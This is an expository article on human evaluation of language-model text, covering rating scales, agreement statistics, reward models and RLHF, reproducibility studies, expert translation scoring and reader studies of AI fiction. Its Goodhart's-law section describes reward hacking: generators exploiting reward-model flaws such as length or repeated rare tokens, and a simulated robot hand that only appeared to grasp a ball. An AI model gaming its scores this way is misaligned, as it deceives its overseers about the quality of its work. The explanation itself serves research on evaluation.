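# Human-based evaluation of language model outputs and its vulnerability to optimisation

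## How people judge generated text, and what optimisation does to a score

Human-based evaluation of generated text means judging the output of a language model or other text generator by its effect on people, such as the marks they give, the version they choose, how long they read or how their bodies respond. Researchers rely on it because many texts have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no fact settles which of two chatbots wrote the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgements. Evaluators want to know about a target quality, such as whether a story is good or an answer is correct, but they record a proxy measure for it, such as a mark out of five.

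Evaluation by language models, which is cheaper, has recently become more common than human evaluation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The share that used a language model as the judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model's verdicts against people's. Where a model judge replaces human readers, its verdicts are useful only as far as they match human judgements, so the quality of those judgements matters even to researchers who no longer collect them.

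### Asking, watching and recording

The most direct way to evaluate generated text is to ask people to rate it. Most studies use a Likert scale, a short range of numbers with a description at each end; *Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of rating coherence from 1 to 9. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used such scales. They take little work, since each rater reads each text once and every text gets its own score. But the scores are hard to interpret, because one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Averaging also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, an assumption that studies tend to leave unstated, according to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022).

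In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts for the same prompt and picks the better one, which avoids the problem of raters using a scale differently. This takes many judgements, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of generators. Comparing 10 generators takes 45 pairs, and comparing 50 takes 1,225. Best-worst scaling saves some of this work, since a rater who picks the best and worst of four texts settles five of the six possible pairs with two choices. Comparisons don't measure absolute quality, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes, and the better of two poor summaries is still poor. Some studies therefore use both comparisons and ratings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a summariser on pairwise preferences, then had raters score its summaries out of seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence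 and overall quality to find out what had improved.

Raters can also mark errors in a text. Scarecrow, a scheme for crowd workers, has them label the errors they find by type. This takes longer than giving a rating, but others can check the labels. It suits translation or factual writing better than fiction, because a story can be free of errors and still be dull.

Evaluators can observe what people do with a text instead of asking them to judge it. They can measure reading time, the number of words an editor changes before approving a draft, or whether people who follow a set of instructions complete the task. When a text has a definite purpose, success at that purpose is close to the quality the evaluator wants to measure, while clicks are further from it. Chatbot companies can collect what Lambert calls implicit feedback, such as when a user asks for a second version of an answer, closes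 the tab or writes an angry message. These signals cost almost nothing to collect and arrive in vast numbers, but each has many causes. A user may close the tab because the answer was useless or because it was complete. Recommendation systems show the risk of optimising for such signals at scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe how large platforms came to optimise for clicks and watch time, which may once have tracked what users valued, and cite work linking the result to misinformation, polarisation and anger.

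Researchers can record bodily signals while people read. An eye tracker, a camera that follows the pupil, logs where the eyes rest and for how long. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show where brain activity rose but trail it by several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages at the scalp within milliseconds but locates their source poorly. Electrodes on the fingers measure sweat, which increases with arousal, and a sensor on the chest or wrist measures the heartbeat. Readers cannot easily fake these signals and do not have to stop reading to produce them. But it is hard to infer a reader's judgement of the text from them. Eyes may linger on a word because it is rare, because it is badly chosen or because the reader enjoys it, and people sweat from fright as well as delight.

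### How far raters agree

One reader's response is weak evidence about a text if another reader would respond differently. The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because raters will often agree by chance. Suppose two raters each label 80 of 100 texts good and the rest bad, and they agree on 70. If both had labelled at random, answering "good" 80% of the time, they would both answer "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the texts and both answer "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would be expected to agree on 68.

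Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that the raters could have achieved above chance. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement that chance would give,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the raters tend to contradict each other. The counts in the example help explain its low kappa. Both raters call 65 texts good, both call 5 bad, and they split on the other 30. Of the 20 texts that one rater calls bad, the other calls 5 bad. That is 25%, only slightly above the 20% expected by chance. If each rater had called 50 texts good, chance would have given 50 agreements, and the same 70 agreements would have produced a kappa of 0.40.

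Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. Its formula is α = 1 − D_o / D_e. Here D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would have disagreed if they had labelled at random. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. In the example, alpha is about 0.07, close to kappa, because both statistics estimate chance from the labels the raters used. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys other statistics, including the older Bennett's S, which assumes that a guesser would use every label equally often. On the same 100 texts, S is 0.40. Neither value is wrong. When nearly all the texts are good, kappa can be low simply because there are few bad texts for raters to agree on. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without the name of the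 statistic and the share of each label.

Low agreement between raters can have several causes. The raters may have been careless, which is more likely when a flat payment per text rewards speed. The question may have been vague, so that one rater judged "quality" by grammar and another by plot. Or the raters may have read carefully and liked different things. The agreement coefficient could be the same in each case, but simple tests help to tell them apart. If raters see a few texts twice, careless raters will contradict their earlier answers more often than those with settled tastes. If the question was vague, a clearer one should raise agreement. If the raters' tastes differ, training them until they agree removes differences the study should have recorded, and the average score may not reflect any actual reader's opinion.

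High agreement between raters can also mislead. James points out that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements, which can inflate agreement, and that oversimplified guidelines can do the same. Reliability means getting the same result on repetition, while validity means measuring the intended thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Raters who mistake confident prose for accurate prose will likewise agree closely without measuring accuracy.

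### From preferences to scores

Pairwise preferences need a further step before anyone can rank generators with them, because a win over a strong opponent is worth more than a win over a weak one. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i and sets the probability that a rater prefers i to j at

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

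where r_i, the score, is the logarithm of the strength. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores count, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, is the same model in larger units. On it a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, a lead of 200 to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%.

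The model places every item on a single line. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must beat C 76% of the time, so the model cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also merges raters with different tastes. If half of them always choose A over B and the other half always choose B, the two items get equal scores, as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

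### Reward models, RLHF and best-of-n selection

Having people judge every text a training run produces would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a model to predict their judgements. This model, called a reward model, takes a prompt and a text and returns a single number. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI built one for summaries of Reddit posts, and their procedure shows the standard steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

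"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. For each post, the researchers sampled summaries from several sources, including this model, and hired raters chose the better of two. The released dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. On a subset, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% for two options in random order, so 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. That is well above chance, but another person would still have made many of the choices differently.

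The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss, a penalty that it tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but now a network computes the scores from the text. The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the raters' choice 2 points above the alternative, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 2.13 if it scores the raters' choice 2 points below. Over thousands of comparisons, the network learns whatever features of a summary predict the raters' choices.

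In the last step the summariser writes, the reward model scores, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the summariser so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

R = r − β log(π_new / π_old),

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the summariser gives to the text now and gave to it before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become ten times as probable loses 2.3β. Averaged over the summariser's output, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the summariser from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model learned its job. RLHF of this kind made the first ChatGPT possible. Developers now combine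 it with other stages, notably training on tasks that a program can check, and in Lambert's account it mainly shapes style and the subtler preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

Best-of-n selection uses a score without training the generator. The generator writes n texts for one prompt, a reward model or a panel of raters scores them, and the user sees only the top one. According to Lambert, related techniques are common in the more expensive tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence between the selected texts and the generator's ordinary output as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Nothing built into reinforcement learning slows the divergence in this way, since each update starts from the generator produced by the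 previous one.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by the law. When scoring generated text, the most important distinction is between selecting texts that scored well by luck and producing texts that exploit a flaw in the score.

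The best-scoring text in a set usually owes part of its score to luck. Suppose a text's score is its quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same variance. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 texts scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, they also contribute equally, on average, to the winning score, about 1.8 each.

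| Texts generated | Score of the top-scoring text | Its quality | Quality of the truly best text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

An evaluator who reports the winner's score claims twice the gain that selection achieved, though the real gain does keep growing with n. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, where tall players are better on average but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that the share of the winning score that reflects quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If this were the only effect, quality would never fall as the score rose. Having fresh raters score the winner again corrects the overstatement, because they do not share the original error and will give it about 1.8 on average. Averaging four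 independent raters per text from the start cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, which raises the quality of the best of 100 from about 1.8 to about 2.2.

That reassurance depends on errors following a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same sum of goal and error with heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. They proved that further selection can then stop improving quality, or even reduce it by giving the highest scores to worse items. At the extreme, the top-scoring item is the one with the largest error. By their rule of thumb for such cases, a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal can be used to choose the top 49% but no smaller group, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Whether a given score has errors like this must be tested. Reward models sometimes do, since Lambert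 mentions models that raised their scores by repeating rare tokens, the fragments of words in which language models write.

Training carries a different risk from selection, because the generator can learn to produce texts that the reward model scores too highly. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison the raters made. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Beyond some length, longer answers stop being better, but the comparisons included none that long, so the score keeps rising. An unchanged generator rarely writes such long texts, and selection will seldom find one unless n is very large. Reinforcement learning can make them the generator's normal output, and Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Length can also mislead within the range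 covered by the comparisons. If informative answers tend to be long, a generator can write longer answers without making them more informative. Quality then stalls or falls while the score rises. This is called overoptimisation, and Gao and colleagues measured the curve it follows.

A generator can learn to exploit rating errors that recur with the same kind of text, but not accidental misclicks, which are unrelated to the text. If all the raters share a recurring error, it cannot be detected from kappa or alpha. A reward model adds recurring errors of its own. It gives the same text the same score every time, so any accident of its training data becomes a fixed feature that a generator can find and exploit.

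Optimisation can exploit the raters' own errors as well as those of the reward model. In a 2017 experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by choosing between short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Collecting new comparisons during training, a common precaution, helps when the reward model predicts raters' judgements poorly. Here it predicted them correctly, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the same mistake.

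## Repeating human evaluations, and replacing crowds with experts

Kappa and alpha measure how far the raters in one study agree, but not whether a second group, given the same texts and instructions, would rank the generators in the same order. Researchers rarely check this, since repeating an evaluation costs money and brings little credit. The largest attempt to do so is ReproHum, a British-funded project to repeat published evaluations in partner labs in several countries and learn what makes their results reproducible.

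### How many evaluations could be repeated

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project chose its experiments. The researchers searched a leading conference and a leading journal in computational linguistics for papers from 2018 to 2022 containing "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They dropped papers that reported no new evaluation, followed participants over a long period, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to evaluators. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information for another lab to repeat the experiment. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant in 37.

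The team then contacted researchers for all 116 papers. It received replies for 39% of the papers and enough detail to continue for only 20. Many of the other researchers had left a student post and had not kept the files. After further rounds of questions, the team had complete descriptions of experiments from 15 papers, or 13%. It picked six experiments, and five had flaws. Some published scores were wrong and made systems look better or worse than they were. One supposedly random order of texts was not random, and one analysis used a preferred participant's judgements instead of an average. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, later reported flaws in every experiment the project had selected, including code that loaded the wrong systems' outputs for people to judge.

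In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) drew 20 more papers at random from a larger pool to check that their original sample was not unusually bad. Only one provided both the texts participants saw and the form they filled in. The team estimates that other researchers could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with help from the original authors. Conferences have since adopted reporting checklists, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) finds that such frameworks have not fully solved the problem.

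### How closely the repeats matched

Belz and colleagues had hoped to copy each original experiment exactly, but they found this unworkable. They reasoned that a sound result should survive small differences in procedure. Where the original design was unclear, they chose a sensible version, which every lab repeating that experiment used. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments.

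Belz and colleagues measure how far a repeated score is from the original with a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. For two scores, this is almost exactly the gap between them divided by their mean, after shifting the scale to start at 0. For example, one generator's readability score fell from 4.71 to 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. The shifted scores are 3.71 and 2.85, so the gap is 0.86, the mean is 3.28 and the coefficient is 26%. They call a coefficient of up to about 10% good, up to about 30% medium, and anything higher poor. They also count how many pairs of systems kept the same order.

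| What evaluators judged | Evaluators (original / repeats) | Coefficient of variation | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries: best and worst of four | 7 / 7 | 1% | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in a paraphrase: better of two | unknown / 120 / 120 | 4% | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers: 1 to 5 | 5 / 5 | 26% | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning kept in a restyled sentence: 0 to 100 | 6 / 6 | 30% | 6 of 15 |
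| Overall quality of summaries: better of two | 4 / 4 / 4 | 34% | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Errors in scientific definitions: yes or no | 2 / 2 | 59% | 1 of 3 |

In the readability experiment, the new evaluators gave every system a lower score but ranked the systems in the same order. The experiment on scientific definitions reproduced less well. In the original, both evaluators found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The most accurate system in the original became the least accurate, and the large differences between systems almost disappeared.

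Belz and colleagues collected 26 such comparisons from 2023 to 2025, each covering one quality such as fluency or coverage. Eight had a coefficient under 10% and five had one above 30%. Experiments tended to give more similar results when repeated if they had more evaluators or offered only two or three possible answers. So did experiments that asked evaluators to choose between texts, which had an average coefficient of 16%, compared with 23% for those that had them rate texts one at a time. Part of that advantage arises because, under best-worst scaling, one system can gain only if another loses, so a harsher group of evaluators cannot lower every score in the way that happened with readability. These features often occur together, so the 26 comparisons cannot show how much each contributes.

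Belz and colleagues looked at repeats published before ReproHum's own and found that no experiment reproduced its full ranking of systems on every quality it measured. The six experiments in the table did better, since three reproduced their full ranking. But the researchers behind these six had kept their materials and agreed to help, so the typical published evaluation may do worse.

Sometimes two repeats of the same experiment contradict each other. In an evaluation of basketball reports, the original raters and those in one repeat ranked a simple template system last for grammar, coherence and conciseness, while raters in the other repeat ranked it first. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, gave the original instructions to groups of language models in three such cases. Each time, the models agreed with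 one another, with the original study and with one of the two repeats. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the other repeat is probably inaccurate. This conclusion is reasonable if that repeat used an unusual sample of raters. The models' agreement is weaker evidence if readers really do differ, because language models trained on similar text may favour the same outputs as the majority.

### How many ratings each text needs

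Small panels are one likely reason for poor repeatability. Of the 28 experiments that ReproHum examined in detail, 17 had fewer than four evaluators per text. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many ratings an evaluation needs to distinguish two models reliably.

Homan and colleagues worked with models that predict human ratings, such as how toxic people will find a post. No existing dataset has enough ratings per item to test the question directly, so they simulated one. They fitted a two-stage statistical model to real datasets, including one of 107,620 posts with five toxicity ratings each. The first stage draws an average and a spread for each item, and the second draws as many individual ratings as the researcher wants. The simulator then produces human ratings, responses from a model A that follow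 the same distribution as the human ratings, and deliberately distorted responses from a model B, so A is better by construction. They typically repeated each simulated experiment 10,000 times and checked whether a standard test detected the difference. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if the models were equally good, and by convention researchers accept a difference when the p-value is below 5%.

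A few ratings can hide a real difference between models, as an invented example shows. Suppose that responses to an item have a standard deviation of 1 point, for people and models alike. Model A is right on average and model B is 0.3 points too high. With five responses per item from each source, A's average differs from the human average by about 0.50 points and B's by about 0.56. These figures are close because most of each difference is due to chance. With 25 responses, the differences fall to about 0.23 and 0.34, and the gap between the models doubles.

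Homan and colleagues found that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items and average error as the measure, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is far more than most studies collect. Detecting a larger difference between models takes fewer ratings.

For a fixed total of ratings, the best way to divide them depends on the statistic. When the measure was the average miss, Homan and colleagues got more reliable results from fewer items with more ratings each, up to about 100 per item. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings worked better, because a small change in a score seldom changes the winner. Most evaluations of generated text use neither measure and simply average the ratings. With N texts and K independent ratings of each, the variance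 of that average is

V_text / N + V_rater / (N × K),

where V_text is the variance between texts and V_rater the variance between raters of the same text. If the budget N × K is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as N grows. An evaluator who only wants a system's average score should therefore spread the ratings over more texts. One who wants to know which individual texts are good, as in best-of-n selection, needs several ratings of each.

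Homan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the shapes of the simulation's distributions by eye and treated every rating as independent, although in practice one harsh rater affects many items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracked raters across items. Its best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

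### The same texts under different methods

Adding raters does not make two studies agree if the studies measure different things. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 76 studies, selected from 1,306 records, in which people judged models' answers on health. Thirty were on clinical medicine and 46 on public health. The studies assessed accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. The clinical studies mostly used panels of clinicians and Likert scales, and focused on agreement with medical guidelines. The public health studies more often mixed different kinds of evaluators, scored answers against written criteria, and focused on whether the public could understand and act on the advice. Yang, Ko and Woo found that the lack of standard measures makes results hard to compare across studies.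 For example, two studies could both report high "quality" when doctors in one rated how well answers followed a guideline and a mixed panel in the other rated how clear the advice was.

The evaluation method can change how models rank even when the texts and the questions stay the same. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues used four language models to answer a question about a page from their institute's internal website. For each model, they picked a good and a bad answer from the 20 it had produced. Different groups of participants then judged these eight texts by rating each one, comparing every pair, choosing the best and worst of four, or saying whether a text met each criterion. GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last under all four methods. Luminous Base came second under pairwise comparison, but Llama-2-70B came second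 under the other three methods.

Popp and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost with enough participants to detect differences between the four models, at €12 an hour. Direct rating came to €169, best-worst choices to €2,179, yes-or-no judgements to €2,492 and pairwise comparison to €3,673. Direct rating was cheap mainly because it needed only 32 participants by their calculation, against 285 to 382 for the other methods. These figures are extrapolated from a small pilot on eight texts, and ReproHum's results favour comparisons, which repeated more closely than ratings did. A cheap method is sensible for telling a very good generator from a very bad one. When generators are closer in quality, the middle of Popp and colleagues' ranking suggests that a second method is worth its cost.

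### Professional translators against crowd workers

Machine translation is a good way to test whether the choice of raters matters, because a professional can compare each translation with its source. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a shared task in which many systems translate the same texts and people score the results. In 2020 the raters scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, the raters were crowd workers, who compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese source. For English to German, they were a mix of researchers and translators.

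In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess outputs from the same contest under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The study covered ten sets of translations for each language pair, including some by humans, with 1,418 segments from English and 2,000 from Chinese. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them assessed each segment in the context of the whole document.

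Under MQM the translator highlights each error, up to five per segment, and labels its type and severity. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's score and a minor one adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, purely subjective objections add nothing, and a segment too garbled to analyse receives 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable. The segment's score is the total, averaged over the translators, so lower is better.

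Suppose a translation turns "the bank refused the loan" into "the bank approved the loan", contains an awkward phrase and uses the wrong style of quotation mark. One translator marks all three problems and records 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. Another marks only the mistranslation and records 5. A third marks the mistranslation as minor, along with the awkward phrase, and records 1 + 1 = 2. The segment's score is (6.1 + 5 + 2) / 3 ≈ 4.4, and the system's score is the average over all segments.

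Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals rate the translations on a single scale from 0 to 6, to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having raters mark errors. The table gives the English-to-German ranks under all four methods.

| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
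| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

Human P, a translation that linguists had deliberately reworded as freely as they could, changed rank the most. WMT's raters ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues infer that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, and mark down free ones even when they are correct. The reversal was even greater for Chinese to English. WMT had scored only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, while the professionals ranked both human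 translations above all eight machines. DiDi fell from second under WMT to ninth of ten, but WMT's top system, VolcTrans, remained the best of the machines.

The two groups of professionals produced nearly the same ranking, although one marked errors and the other only gave marks out of six, so most of the change in the ranking came from who did the judging. Error marking helped with finer distinctions. On Chinese to English, DiDi and Tencent were 0.04 points apart on the simple scale and 0.29 apart under MQM. Developers can also use the list of errors to see what to fix. The comparison between crowd and professionals is imperfect because three professionals rated each segment but only one crowd worker did. This difference would make the crowd ranking noisier, but it would not lower the scores of free translations in particular.

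Automatic metrics are programs that score a translation without a human judge. Freitag and colleagues found that almost all of those they tested agreed better with the professionals' MQM ranking than the crowd's WMT scores did. Researchers had been validating such metrics against the WMT scores, so a metric could have appeared worse because it was closer to expert judgement.

### Whether experts are worth the cost

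Professional translators also disagree with each other. In the English-to-German study, the strictest of the six recorded an average of 2.45 error points per segment and the most lenient recorded 1.69. For Chinese to English, the averages ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, and one translator assigned more than three times as many points for fluency errors as another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of MQM raters of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. This agreement is moderate, but significantly higher than for the simpler rating methods.

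Much of this disagreement did little harm to the ranking because Freitag and colleagues had each translator assess all ten versions of the same documents, in random order and without knowing which system had produced which. A strict translator therefore lowered every system's score by a similar amount. The crowd's preference for literal translations could not cancel out, because it favoured some translations over others. Adding more crowd workers with the same preference would have produced the same wrong ranking more consistently.

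Experts also miss errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had experts review error marks made earlier by themselves, a colleague or a program, and found that this second pass improved the ratings. But crowds and less skilled assessors miss far more. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the marks of highly skilled translators with those of WMT's annotators on the same translations. The skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators found, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the skilled translators found. The overlap alone does not prove that every extra mark is a real error, and people who mark more will match more of anyone else's marks. Still, fussiness alone would not explain why the skilled translators caught nearly everything the others caught.

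Cost is the more serious objection. Freitag and colleagues calculated how many segments professionals must assess per system to reproduce the full study's ranking with an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9 (about 95% of system pairs in the same order). With one translator per segment, they needed 951 for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. They also found that a fixed number of assessments gives a more reliable ranking when spread over many documents, with three consecutive sentences from each, as expected from the variance formula.

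WMT has since moved to a faster form of expert evaluation called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators highlight errors as in MQM but do not classify them by type, then use the highlights to guide an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that the organisers evaluated 60 systems and collected human judgements for 15 of the 30 language pairs. Professional annotators used ESA for 13 of those pairs and MQM for the other two; WMT lists Japanese to Chinese as one of the two. In October 2026, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) still described MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards at WMT.

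The same paper presents an automatic evaluator that finds errors as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost. Such automatic scores make frequent testing affordable, but using them to decide a contest is risky because developers can optimise for them. Some translation systems already use an automatic metric for best-of-n selection. The organisers of WMT25 published an early ranking based on such metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), warned that it might favour these systems, and later replaced it with the human ranking.

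There is a strong case for paying experts when they can check something that other raters cannot. For example, a translator can identify a word in the source that was mistranslated, and another translator can confirm the error. Crowd workers remain useful when the differences between outputs are large or when the evaluation is meant to measure how ordinary readers respond. Fiction has no source text to check against, so when experts and lay readers disagree, the difference may be one of taste.

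## Short stories judged by critics, students and ordinary readers

Studies comparing fiction by language models with fiction by people have reached opposite results. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers often preferred AI-generated poems to those of famous poets, including Shakespeare. In the same year, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues showed literary experts sets of four stories, one from *The New Yorker* and three that language models wrote from a one-sentence summary of that story's plot. The experts ranked the human story first in 89% of the sets. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists six such comparisons. AI won the two judged by ordinary readers and lost the two judged by literary experts.

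In other studies, ordinary readers mostly favoured AI stories, but not always. In a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, 1,682 people rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 380 people read a story by either ChatGPT or a student. The researchers found no difference in how entertaining the stories were, but ChatGPT's drew readers in less.

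### A separate model for each reader

Marco and colleagues suspected that the results conflict because readers value different things in a story. To test this, they pooled five public datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers.

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | How often readers preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | A small model trained on synopses | 58% |
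| 10 crowd workers | 96 stories written for online prompts | Ten older generators, such as GPT-2 | Human stories scored higher on every criterion |
| 10 creative writing students | 5 comic stories | 12 language models | 23% |
| 6 critics, editors and teachers | 60 synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | 12 *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

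They described each text by 17 features that a program can measure. These include average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how much the mood varies, how closely each sentence follows from the last, and how predictable the wording is to a language model.

The next step was to work out which features mattered to each reader. Some readers mark more harshly than others, so Marco and colleagues put each reader's scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

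value = (score − reader's lowest score) / (reader's highest score − reader's lowest score).

If a reader's scores run from 12 to 32, a story they score 27 gets a value of (27 − 12)/(32 − 12) = 0.75. For every two stories that a reader valued differently, the researchers subtracted one story's features from the other's and recorded which story the reader preferred. For example, the preferred story might have sentences six words longer and a less cheerful tone. A student who scored 13 stories supplies up to 78 pairs, though these still rest on only 13 judgements.

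For each reader, Marco and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that predicts by vote, to predict the preferred story from the differences in features. They measured how much each of the 17 features contributed to the predictions, then used a clustering program to group the readers by these measurements. Expertise was not an input, but the two resulting groups largely matched it. Sentence length, sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability mattered most in the group that included most of the business students and crowd workers. Variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes of mood counted for more in the other group, which included most of the critics and professional writers. The creative writing students were divided between the two.

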